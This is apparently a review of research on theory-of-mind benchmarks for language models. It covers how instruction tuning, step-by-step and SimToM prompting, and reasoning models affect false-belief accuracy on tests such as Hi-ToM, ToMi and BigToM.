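In one test item by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive contains only audio files but "confusingly" has a label that says "video files". An engineer who has never seen the drive hears from her boss that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label. Then she reads the label. The benchmark's correct answer is that she believes the drive contains audio. However, the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody in the story will be confused, and a model that relies on this cue will answer that she expects video.

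Shapira and colleagues speculated that, for this reason, tuning makes models give too much weight to the false label. To test this conjecture, researchers would have to give such items to base and tuned versions of the same model, with and without words like "confusingly".

### GPT-4's reluctance to commit

There is better evidence that a tuned model can make the right inference and still lose marks. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They ran each test in 15 separate sessions per model and compared the results with human participants' results. All three models did almost perfectly on the false-belief test. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on every test except the one on faux pas.

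In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The last question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill but said it was unclear from the story whether Lisa knew. The scoring counts this as an error. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew.

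Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might identify several possibilities without being able to rank them. Or it might identify the most likely one but avoid committing to it, which they call hyperconservatism. To test these explanations, they instead asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5, which had failed nearly every item on the original test, also improved, but it needed a further prompt on about 3% of items and still made occasional mistakes.

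The original score therefore understated what GPT-4 could infer. Llama 2's score overstated its ability. It beat the human participants on the faux pas test, with a perfect score in all but one session. But the right answer to the last question is always no, so a model that always assumes the speaker didn't know would get it right. After varying how likely it was that the speaker knew, Strachan and colleagues concluded that Llama 2's lead was illusory and possibly came from a bias towards assuming ignorance.

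They suggest that GPT-4's caution may come from measures that restrain what GPT models say. This is plausible, but they had no base version of GPT-4 to compare it with. The Llama 2 model was also tuned for chat, yet it readily committed to answers on the same items. So if tuning did make GPT-4 cautious, the cause was probably something specific to OpenAI's training.

### Base and instruct versions of the same models

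Kouwenhoven and colleagues avoided several of these problems by comparing base and instruct versions within families of open models. They used log-odds on unfinished sentences, so scores did not depend on whether a model could follow a question or would commit to an answer. Their regression predicted whether each answer was right from the model's size, its type of training, the character's belief, the cue and the interactions among these. It also gave each version of a model family its own baseline, so a tuned Llama 3.1 model was compared mainly with an untuned one.

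The instruct models did better than the base models. The coefficient for the log-odds of a correct answer (a different quantity from the log-odds of the two locations) was 0.33, with a 95% credible interval from 0.07 to 0.57. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy, this means a rise to about 58%, with an interval from about 52% to 64%.

Tuning brought an additional gain on false-belief passages that end in an action, which are especially hard for base models. The coefficient for this gain was 0.37, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.72, so the additional gain could be close to zero.

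The first coefficient may describe only one type of passage rather than an average over all of them. In a regression with interactions like these, a coefficient often applies only to a reference condition. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't state which condition that was, but their software's default settings would make it false-belief passages with "thinks". Their coefficient for action cues (−1.11) also makes more sense if it refers only to false beliefs. They report it as showing that action cues are harder than "thinks" overall, but in their figures for OLMo 2 at the end of the main pretraining stage, average accuracy over both belief conditions is slightly higher with an action (about 64%) than with "thinks" (about 59%).

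On that reading, both gains from tuning concern false beliefs. Together they would total 0.70 for false-belief passages with an action, enough to raise a model from 30% to about 46%. Tuning would recover about a third of what base models lose when an action replaces "thinks". But neither coefficient would show that balanced accuracy had improved, because balanced accuracy also depends on the true-belief passages.

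Kouwenhoven and colleagues designed this comparison partly to test whether tuning affects models the way pressure to cooperate affects people. They call the answer nuanced because tuned models improve overall but still respond very differently depending on the belief condition and the cue.

### Stage by stage through OLMo 2

OLMo 2's developers released a version of each model after each tuning stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR), so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could also compare the stages.

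False-belief accuracy rose somewhat in the smaller models after tuning, with SFT and DPO contributing most. The 32-billion-parameter model gained the least because it already did well on false-belief passages before tuning and had little room to improve.

True-belief accuracy mostly stayed the same, but it fell sharply in the 32B model and also fell in the 1B model on passages with an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may have learned the general plot of false-belief stories so well that it ignored signs that a particular story was different. That would explain why tuning didn't help the model, but not why tuning lowered its true-belief accuracy.

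The drop in the 1B model may have occurred simply because tuning made the model less likely to name the object's final place. Before tuning, it named that place in about three quarters of the passages with an action, whether or not the character had seen the move. Naming it less often would lower the true-belief score and raise the false-belief score, even if the model became no better at using what the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that tuning gave the model misconceptions about what characters know, but misconceptions are hardly needed to explain the drop, since the model did not respond to the character's knowledge even before tuning.

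The 7B model's accuracy on false-belief passages with "thinks" rose from 56.2% at the end of the main pretraining stage to nearly 100% after all the tuning stages. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that a further training stage between these two points made no meaningful difference. The tuned model still did much worse when the cue was an action, and it also did worse on true-belief passages with "thinks". So the improvement was greatest where the verb itself points to the right answer, and it is weak evidence of belief tracking.

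The 13B model provides the best evidence that tuning can help with beliefs. Rivière and colleagues tested the 1B, 7B and 13B models at the same training stages and found a marked improvement at 13B on false-belief passages with an action. They consider this condition the most informative because the last sentence does not hint at a mistake, and a model that simply names the object's real location gets it wrong. The 13B model's accuracy on passages with "thinks" hardly changed, so tuning did not remove its tendency to treat "thinks" as a sign of a mistake.

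Kouwenhoven and colleagues list no drop in true-belief accuracy for the 13B model. Together, the two studies therefore suggest that the model became better at distinguishing true-belief from false-belief stories when the cue was an action, rather than just changing which place it named by default. A small general shift towards the original place could still account for some of the gain if many of the model's wrong answers on false-belief passages had been only slightly more probable than the right ones.

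Small samples add to the uncertainty. Each accuracy is based on only 48 passages, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and probably more because the passages are versions of the same few stories.

### Why the study of 41 models found no clear effect

Trott and colleagues ran a regression on 41 open models, 21 of them tuned, and found no statistically significant effect of instruction tuning on either accuracy or how closely a model's log-odds matched people's answers.

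The tuned models did score higher on average, with 59.4% of the passages right. The average for the whole sample was 56.4%, so the 20 base models averaged about 53%. But the base group included all the Pythia models, which have no tuned versions in the study and were trained on much less text than OLMo 2. Part of the six-point gap may come from Pythia rather than from tuning. The regression was meant to correct for differences in size and training text, but not for other differences between families.

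The statistical analyses also differ. Trott and colleagues reduced each model to one average accuracy, so their regression had 41 data points for estimating the effects of size, training text and tuning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed thousands of individual answers and accounted for differences between model families, which makes small effects easier to detect. But the passages come from 12 stories, and their regression did not account for the likely correlation between answers to versions of the same story. Their intervals may therefore be too narrow, and two of the intervals for tuning already come close to zero.

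Averaging can also hide a gain in one condition. If tuning raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on false-belief passages with an action and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would rise by only five points, because those passages make up a quarter of the test. A loss on true-belief passages could cancel that five-point rise. OLMo 2 13B may be an example. Trott and colleagues list its base and tuned versions together as the best performers in their sample, although Rivière and colleagues found a marked gain from tuning on one type of passage.

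Trott and colleagues do not report the size of the tuning coefficient or its uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether their data rule out an improvement as large as the one Kouwenhoven and colleagues found, or whether there were too few data to detect one. The two studies therefore don't necessarily disagree, even though the result was significant in only one of them.

Both studies include OLMo 2, but one tests Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 while the other tests Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Tuning recipes change between generations, so the average effect of tuning may well differ between the samples. Tuned models also vary a good deal. Among the seven larger models that Trott and colleagues tested through an online service, the best (Llama 3 70B) and the worst (Mixtral 8x7B) were both instruct versions.

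Both studies relied on sentence completion, so the prompt format does not explain their disagreement. But this format could have led both to underestimate tuned models, which developers train to answer requests. Trott and colleagues checked this by also giving the tuned models the question format. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but statistically significant gain, and the best models did not improve.

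This makes it unlikely, at least on this test, that tuned models have much extra ability that shows only when they are asked a question. But the question format still supplies the start of the answer, so the check didn't measure what a model would write on its own. Tuning could help more when models write the whole answer, since an untuned model may not answer at all. Tuned models may also benefit more from prompts that ask for intermediate steps, but neither study used such prompts.

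### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Most of these tests measure whether a model can infer what someone believes or predict what they will do. A chat model also has to act on such predictions, and tuning may affect the two abilities differently. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. A person who predicts that a friend will be late normally plans for it, but a language model may make the same prediction and then not act on it.

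Researchers tested base and chat versions of Llama 2 with the game Rock, Paper, Scissors. The opponent played the same move in all 100 rounds, so a player that noticed could win almost every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured how often a model correctly predicted the opponent's next move and its regret, which is how many fewer points it scored per round than perfect play would have. A player that chose its moves at random would have a regret of about 1.

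They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had always played the best response to its own prediction. The table shows all three measures.

| Llama 2 version | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round in play | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 95.6% | 0.972 | 0.066 |
| 7B chat | 94.3% | 0.904 | 0.085 |
| 13B base | 96.7% | 1.015 | 0.049 |
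| 13B chat | 93.7% | 0.891 | 0.095 |
| 70B base | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| 70B chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |

At every size, the chat model predicted the opponent slightly worse than the base model but played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive because tuning moves a model away from its original objective of predicting what comes next in a sequence and towards making decisions in an interaction. An opponent that always plays Rock produces a simple sequence, so a base model should predict it well without attributing any belief or intention to the opponent.

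The difference in prediction is more certain than the difference in play. The uncertainty intervals for regret in play overlap at all three sizes, so the chat models' advantage might be due to chance, although they did better at every size. The advantage is also small compared with the points the models missed by not acting on their own predictions. Over 100 rounds, the 70B chat model earned about 14 points and the base model about 3, when either could have earned around 90 by acting on its predictions. A simple program that counted the opponent's past moves and learned from its own results earned about 92.

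## Step-by-step and perspective-taking prompts

A model that answers a belief question in one word has to work out the answer without writing down any intermediate steps. A prompt can have the model write those steps first, with no further training. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so whatever it worked out early on, such as who was in the room, is still available when it answers.

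To work out where a character believes an object is, it helps to list the events, note who saw each one, and record where each character last saw the object. Each character will believe the object is still there, even if it has since been moved.

### A second-order question in written steps

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, print a typical Hi-ToM story. Sophia, Jacob, Lily, Lucas and Alexander enter a bathroom where a green pepper is in a blue suitcase. They leave one at a time, and some of them move the pepper first. Suppose the question is where Lucas thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is. The written steps could amount to this table:

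| Event | Where the pepper is now | Who sees the event |
|---|---|---|
| All five enter | Blue suitcase | All five |
| Sophia moves the pepper and leaves | Blue bottle | All five |
| Jacob leaves | Blue bottle | Jacob, Lily, Lucas, Alexander |
| Lily moves the pepper and leaves | Green pantry | Lily, Lucas, Alexander |
| Lucas leaves | Green pantry | Lucas, Alexander |
| Alexander moves the pepper and leaves | Blue suitcase | Alexander |

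Jacob last saw the pepper in the blue bottle, so he still believes it is there. Lucas saw Jacob leave before Lily moved the pepper, so he knows that Jacob missed the move. The answer is therefore the blue bottle. A model that gave the pepper's real location would say "blue suitcase", and one that gave Lucas's own belief would say "green pantry". A wrong answer can therefore show which step failed.

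The reversed question, which asks where Jacob thinks Lucas believes the pepper is, has the same answer for a different reason. Jacob doesn't know about Lily's move, so he has no reason to think that Lucas believes the pepper is anywhere but the blue bottle. If everyone starts in one room and nobody returns or talks afterwards, a model could answer any nested question, whether it names two characters or four, by finding which of them left first and giving the object's location at that moment. It would still need to know who saw what, but it would not need to represent one character's beliefs about another's beliefs.

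In half of the Hi-ToM stories, characters can break the rule by lying. *HI-TOM* gives each story a list of assumptions that determine who believes whom. A listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. For example, if Alexander announced that the pepper was in a red bottle, the other four characters would believe him. None of the others would believe Sophia if she announced it, although she would think they did.

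Step-by-step reasoning can also contain errors. Gong and colleagues read the reasoning behind models' incorrect answers and found several recurring mistakes. Some models updated a character's belief after an object was moved, even though the character had not seen the move. Others confused one character's knowledge with another's, or treated a character's claim as if it had moved the object.

### Sixteen scenarios and four prompts

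The best-known early success came from Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*. They adapted 16 short scenarios from brain-imaging research, each with a yes-or-no question. In one, Sarah puts her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later leaves them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah assumes the shoes are under her dress. Another 16 scenarios, used as controls, were about things like photographs and maps instead of people's beliefs.

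The study tested GPT-4 and three versions of GPT-3.5 with four prompts: the question alone, the question with "Let's think step by step", the question after two worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, and the question with both the examples and the instruction. Each model answered each question 20 times, giving 320 answers per prompt.

GPT-4 got nearly 80% right with the question alone. The instruction raised its score by 10 percentage points, and the combined prompt raised it to 100%. With the combined prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from about 50% to 91%, and Davinci-3 (the November 2022 model in Kosinski's study) from about 63% to 83%. Davinci-2 did not improve.

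The 125 people who took the same test online got 87% right. They had 18 seconds to read each scenario and then answered on a new screen, whereas the models could access the text throughout. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey warn against comparing the human and model scores directly.

Much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain may have come from giving a definite answer more often. When it was given only the question, most of its errors were replies that the scenario did not give enough information, which counted as wrong. Both worked examples end with a definite answer, so they show the model that it should give one. GPT-4 lost marks on the faux pas test for a similar reason.

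The examples could also have taught the models to answer "no", since that is the answer in both. But that cannot explain GPT-4's perfect score, because the answer to eight of the 16 test questions is "yes". A more serious limitation is that none of the scenarios has a matching true-belief version, such as one in which Sarah watches her sister move the shoes. The study therefore cannot show whether balanced accuracy improved.

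Davinci-2 was the only one of the four models without RLHF, and Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may have enabled the others to benefit from the prompts. Davinci-3 is a fairly close comparison, because OpenAI described it as an upgraded Davinci-2 with RLHF. But this is only one pair of models, and the upgrade may have included other changes.

### Worked examples with no beliefs in them

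The worked examples about beliefs share a pattern that a model could copy, in which someone is away when something happens and so doesn't know about it. To check whether the models were copying it, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey replaced these examples with two other sets. One was about outdated pictures, such as an explorer's map of an island that is now mostly under water. The other required everyday inferences. In one example, Lucy takes her roommate's lunch to work by mistake, and the question is whether the roommate will have her own lunch to eat.

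All the examples raised accuracy on questions about beliefs. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey conclude that the examples got the models to answer in a step-by-step way that helps with many tasks, and did not just give them a pattern to copy. They also found that examples about beliefs helped Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with eight scenarios that required other kinds of inference.

The map examples are weaker evidence for this than they seem. An old map and a false belief both preserve an earlier state of the world, so both call for similar reasoning. The model has to work out when the map was made or the belief was formed, and ignore what happened later. It could learn to do this from the island example and apply it to the question about Sarah's shoes. The lunch example is a better test because it has no such parallel with false belief.

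The test was also very small. It included only the scenarios that a model had mostly or always got wrong without help, four for GPT-4 and six for Davinci-3. Davinci-3 had scored 0% on its six, so no prompt could lower its score. A fairer test would also have included scenarios that the models had got right, to check whether the new examples made those answers worse.

If the result holds up, it suggests that the models could already make the required inferences, and that the prompts got them to write these out and reach a conclusion rather than teaching them anything about beliefs. Scores without such prompts would then understate what a model can do, and the gain from prompting would not be specific to theory of mind.

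### Longer stories

Step-by-step prompting helped much less on Hi-ToM. In June 2023, *HI-TOM* compared two prompts without worked examples, one asking only for the answer and the other for a step-by-step explanation. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 rose from 58.1% to 59.9% and Claude Instant from 45.7% to 46.3%, while the open model Guanaco fell from 33.3% to 31.0%. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo improved substantially, from 27.5% to 35.5%.

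On the stories with lies, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse when it wrote out steps, though some did only slightly worse. *HI-TOM* suggests that a false claim can cause an error in one step, which later steps then build on. The number of steps alone could also lower accuracy. If a question takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The two-sentence scenarios about shoes and lunches need far fewer steps.

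Results on other benchmarks are also mixed. Sarıtaş and colleagues report that step-by-step prompts lowered the average English score of ten models on ToMBench by 2.1%. On FANToM, the prompts helped mainly with identifying which characters were unaware of something. On BigToM, the instruction alone had inconsistent effects, but adding a single worked example improved results in every condition. This fits the 2023 results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gained 6 points from the instruction and 25 from the worked examples. Unlike the instruction, a worked example shows the model which facts to look for.

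More recent models seem to benefit more on Hi-ToM. Gong and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's, with its reasoning mode off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. The size of these gains is uncertain because their main results list higher scores without the prompt, 69.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 58.6% for Qwen3-32B. From those baselines, the gains would be about 3 and 6 points instead of 6 and 12.

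Qwen3-32B is also an imperfect example of a model without reasoning training, because it uses the same parameters whether its reasoning mode is on or off. Its training to reason at length may therefore have also improved the shorter steps it writes on request.

### SimToM: filter the story, then ask

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SimToM, a method that tells a model to separate what a character knows from what the reader knows. A general instruction to think step by step does not do this. The idea comes from simulation theory, according to which people understand others by imagining themselves in their position and reasoning from there.

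SimToM uses two prompts. In the first, the model reads the story and shortens it to the events that a particular character knows about. In the second, the model takes the role of that character and answers the original question from the shortened story alone. If Avi moves a ball to the basket while Jim is away, Jim's shortened story should leave out the move.

Wilf and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 ToMi questions and 800 BigToM questions, each with two possible answers. They emphasised the false-belief results, but their appendix also gives the true-belief scores needed to calculate balanced accuracy. Each cell below shows false-belief, true-belief and balanced accuracy, in that order, as rounded percentages.

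| Benchmark and model | Question alone | Step-by-step prompt | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, Llama 2 7B | 28 / 51 / 40 | 24 / 59 / 41 | 40 / 47 / 43 |
| ToMi, Llama 2 13B | 39 / 50 / 45 | 17 / 64 / 40 | 36 / 72 / 54 |
| ToMi, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67 / 54 / 61 | 34 / 78 / 56 | 81 / 51 / 66 |
| ToMi, GPT-4 | 26 / 91 / 58 | 74 / 62 / 68 | 88 / 82 / 85 |
| BigToM, Llama 2 7B | 48 / 60 / 54 | 32 / 66 / 49 | 71 / 44 / 57 |
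| BigToM, Llama 2 13B | 41 / 62 / 51 | 52 / 60 / 56 | 62 / 54 / 58 |
| BigToM, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 / 92 / 66 | 56 / 96 / 76 | 71 / 93 / 82 |
| BigToM, GPT-4 | 89 / 96 / 93 | 93 / 98 / 96 | 92 / 98 / 95 |

SimToM improved balanced accuracy for every model on both benchmarks, but often by much less than it improved false-belief scores. On BigToM, Llama 2 7B gained 23 points on false beliefs and lost about 16 on true ones. This would happen if the model cut too much from the story, including events that the character had seen.

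The largest improvement was GPT-4's on ToMi, especially on first-order questions. Given the question alone, GPT-4 got 2% of the false-belief questions and 99.5% of the true-belief questions right, so it almost always named the object's real location. With SimToM it got 95% and 92.5% right. Its answers now depended on what the character had seen, which a change in its default answer cannot explain.

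SimToM helped GPT-4 less with second-order questions, where false-belief accuracy rose from 49% to 80.5% but true-belief accuracy fell from 82% to 71%. The method filters the story from only one character's perspective. If the question is where Lucas thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is, the shortened story contains what Lucas saw, but the model still has to work out what Jacob missed.

The step-by-step prompt was less reliable. On ToMi, it halved GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-belief accuracy and raised its true-belief accuracy, while for GPT-4 it raised false-belief accuracy and lowered true-belief accuracy. These changes seem to be partly shifts in which location a model tends to choose. Combining the answers from several GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoning chains left its false-belief accuracy at about 34%, so occasional bad chains don't fully explain the low score.

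### Why one combined prompt does worse

When Wilf and colleagues also put both SimToM instructions into a single prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-belief accuracy dropped from 81% to 59% on ToMi and from 71% to 51% on BigToM. The model often answered with what was true in the story instead of what the character believed. They take this as support for making perspective-taking a separate step.

Using two prompts may help because the second should leave out the sentence about the unseen move. In a single prompt, that sentence is still there when the model answers, so the model has to choose between the old location and the new one. The number of prompts does not seem to matter in itself. When the first prompt asked for general step-by-step reasoning instead of a filtered story, accuracy fell to 32% on ToMi and 37% on BigToM.

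Accuracy depends heavily on how well the story is filtered. Wilf and colleagues paid four people to write the shortened stories for a sample of questions, without showing them the questions. Given these versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 96% of the false-belief questions right on both benchmarks. When the model did the filtering itself, adding three examples of correct filtering to the first prompt raised its scores to 85.5% on ToMi and 90.5% on BigToM.

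### How much the prompt designer has done

The 96% result does not show that GPT-3.5 Turbo can reason about beliefs, because the annotators did the part that requires theory of mind when they removed every event that Jim missed. The remaining story mentions only one place for the ball, so the model needs only reading comprehension to answer where Jim thinks it is, just as it would to answer where the ball is.

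In ordinary SimToM the model does the filtering itself, but with considerable help. A script picks out the character from the question or story. On ToMi the prompt also states that characters know about everything they do and everything that happens in a room while they are there, but not what happens there after they leave. These rules are most of what a person needs to know about belief to solve a ToMi question.

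The BigToM prompt reveals even more of the solution. It states that the story contains an unexpected event. It then instructs the model to return the whole story if the last sentence says that the character notices the event, and otherwise only the part before the event. The task becomes checking one sentence and cutting the text at the right point, and this procedure would not work for a story with a different structure.

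Wilf and colleagues tested whether the ToMi rules alone could explain their results by adding them to the other prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the question alone, the rules raised false-belief accuracy only from 67.25% to 71.5%, and they conclude that the rules do not inflate SimToM's advantage. But with the step-by-step prompt, the rules raised accuracy from 34% to 78.75%, close to SimToM's 81%. Most of SimToM's 47-point lead over step-by-step prompting on these questions was therefore due to the rules.

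SimToM still did slightly better, with a balanced accuracy of 66% against about 63% for the step-by-step prompt with rules. It also did better on factual questions about where the object was at the beginning or end. Using two prompts therefore helped this model, but only slightly. The study does not include this comparison for GPT-4, which gained the most.

Filtering also suits these benchmarks because their narrator reports everything, so a model can take a character's perspective just by leaving out what the character doesn't know. Outside such stories, a reader often has to infer what someone knows from little evidence. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday situations. When asked why someone had not replied to a message, GPT-3.5 Turbo used a passing mention of studying to suggest, correctly, that the person might be busy with schoolwork. In other cases it invented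 details, and once it based a whole perspective on something not in the text.

### Keeping the belief record outside the answer

Other methods add structure by keeping an explicit record of beliefs. SymbolicToM, from 2023, uses a language model to build a graph of what each character believes, including what characters think others believe. A hand-written program then uses the graph to answer the question. The program makes the nested reasoning reliable, but only if the story can be turned into a graph. Wilf and colleagues doubt that this would work for more natural stories such as those in BigToM.

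TimeToM adds a timeline to the story, which makes it easier to match each event with the characters who were present. Sarıtaş and colleagues report that, with the same models, it outperformed step-by-step prompting and SimToM on ToMi and BigToM.

PercepToM starts from the finding that models can often identify what a character sees or hears but fail to infer what the character believes as a result. It guides the model through the inference in stages. In SimToM, GPT-3.5 Turbo did well once it had the right perspective. The two results are compatible if the difficulty lies in setting aside what the character did not perceive. A model may correctly identify that Jim missed the move, yet the ball's new location may still influence its answer.

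Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues introduced thought tracing in 2025 for cases where the story leaves it unclear what a character thinks. The model writes several hypotheses about the character's mental state and updates them as the story unfolds, giving more weight to those that make the character's next action likely and less to those that do not. This approximates Bayesian inference, with the language model both generating the hypotheses and judging how well they fit.

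DEL-ToM, also from 2025, has a model write several possible sequences of belief updates, scores them with a second network, and takes the answer from the highest-scoring sequence. The second network learns from examples labelled by a simulator based on dynamic epistemic logic, a formal theory of how events change what people know and believe.

These methods differ in how much they leave to the language model. In SymbolicToM, people wrote the algorithm that turns the record into an answer. In DEL-ToM, a formal logic determines which updates count as correct during training. Thought tracing leaves more of the judgement to the language model, although people still designed the procedure for weighing hypotheses. A higher score with any of these methods therefore can't be credited to the language model alone.

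### Recent tests on small open models

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* compared several of these prompts on three open models in October 2026. The prompts included a plain step-by-step prompt, SimToM, a prompt version of SymbolicToM, and a "scratchpad" with a template for tracking beliefs. Besides Hi-ToM, the paper used OpenToM, whose questions include first-order beliefs that take several steps to infer, and DynToM, which covers mental states that change from scene to scene. The table shows percentage accuracy with the question alone and with the best prompt for each model and benchmark.

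| Model | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | DynToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4 → 47.5 | 42.5 → 48.8 | 19.7 → 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.7 → 43.8 | 40.5 → 45.6 | 35.7 → 38.4 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 32.6 → 34.8 | 35.6 → 35.8 | 13.0 → 14.4 |

The gains range from almost nothing to about six points, far below the gain from SimToM with GPT-4 on ToMi. They probably overestimate what any one prompt would add, because each is the best of several results. No prompt was best in every case, and SimToM came first only for Qwen on OpenToM. DynToM questions have seven or eight options, so GPT-oss was close to chance with or without these prompts.

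Including answered questions in the prompt helped Llama and Qwen much more. With up to four such questions from the same group of stories, both models reached about 60% on Hi-ToM, and GPT-oss reached 39.5%. If the prompt includes answers about the same story, a model may improve by repeating one of them, without having learned to track beliefs. Several questions about one Hi-ToM story can have the same answer, just as "blue bottle" was correct whether the question was about Lucas's view of Jacob or Jacob's view of Lucas. On OpenToM, answered questions also helped Llama and Qwen, but GPT-oss dropped from 35.6% to 28.9%.

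## Models trained to reason before answering

Reasoning models write out steps without being prompted to, but they learned to do so mostly on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming. That training may have had nothing to do with tracking what different people know, such as which characters in a story saw a book being moved.

Some habits learned in reasoning training could still help a model track what characters believe. A model that has learned to list the facts of a problem and reason from them step by step could list the events of a story and who saw them, then infer each character's beliefs. But a model that keeps rechecking its work may also abandon a correct answer. It may also recognise a Sally-Anne story early and write a long justification of the usual answer.

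Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones and tended to fail when they wrote the most. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning made models' answers more reliable.

### Five comparisons on three benchmarks

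Gong and colleagues tested nine models on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. The table pairs each reasoning model with its closest ordinary counterpart and gives percentage accuracy, with the ordinary model first.

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
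| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

Some of these pairs are better matched than others. Qwen3 uses the same parameters in both modes. The two DeepSeek models share a base model but differ in their later training. OpenAI's models are closed, so outsiders can't tell what else separates GPT-4o from o3. Gong and colleagues say the ordinary models won most of the Hi-ToM comparisons, but without o4-mini, which is a small model, the ordinary and reasoning models won two each.

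The reasoning models did better on ToMBench in every pair, and some improved a lot on its belief questions. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6% to 83.3% on the belief questions, and R1 scored 90.2%, compared with 81.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Questions about desires showed no such pattern.

On ToMATO, the reasoning model in each pair did worse, by half a point to six points. The correct answers are a character's private thoughts, so a model could reason sensibly about the conversation and still choose a different plausible thought.

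### Accuracy by order of belief

The Hi-ToM results look quite different when split by order of belief. Gong and colleagues' counts imply 240 questions per order, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points.

| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.9 | 69.2 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 38.3 |
| o3 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 73.3 | 62.5 | 46.7 |
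| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.6 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 85.0 | 67.9 | 42.1 | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 97.1 | 62.9 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 100 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 |

On first-order questions, which are the closest to the Sally-Anne test, every reasoning model beat its counterpart. o3 led by 22 points, Qwen3-32B by about 15 and R1 by 11. Only some models fell behind their counterparts on higher-order questions, and none did so before the second order. R1 trailed DeepSeek-V3 by 41 points on fourth-order questions, while o3 and Qwen3-32B stayed ahead of their counterparts at every order.

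*Mind the Perspective* (2026) also reports that accuracy on Hi-ToM generally fell with order for its baseline methods, which it tested on 400 of the benchmark's questions. But a fourth-order question does not necessarily require four levels of nesting. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) audited 120 questions of each order to find how many levels the story requires. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions needed all four. The average number of levels needed rose only from 1.40 for second-order questions to 2.07 for fourth-order ones.

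In the green pepper story, for example, answering the question only requires finding which of the named characters left first. DeepSeek-V3's scores hardly change after the first order, as expected if the later questions are only slightly deeper. Nesting alone is a less convincing explanation for R1's fall from 50.8% to 19.6%. But fourth-order questions also name more characters, so a model that works through the characters one by one will write more.

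### Longer reasoning and lower scores

Gong and colleagues attribute the losses to excessive reasoning, which they call slow thinking collapse. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, and its correct answers are shorter. This alone does not show that long reasoning causes errors, because a hard question can lead to both long reasoning and a wrong answer. They therefore also varied the amount of reasoning.

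OpenAI's reasoning models have a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden reasoning they do before answering. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort and 69.3% at the highest. The setting made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks.

Gong and colleagues capped the reasoning of open models directly. When a chain reached a set number of tokens, a program closed the thinking section and the model had to answer. With a 1,500-token cap, Qwen3-8B's score on Hi-ToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, compared with 55.8% with reasoning off. On ToMATO, a 1,000-token cap raised Qwen3-32B's score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its score with reasoning off.

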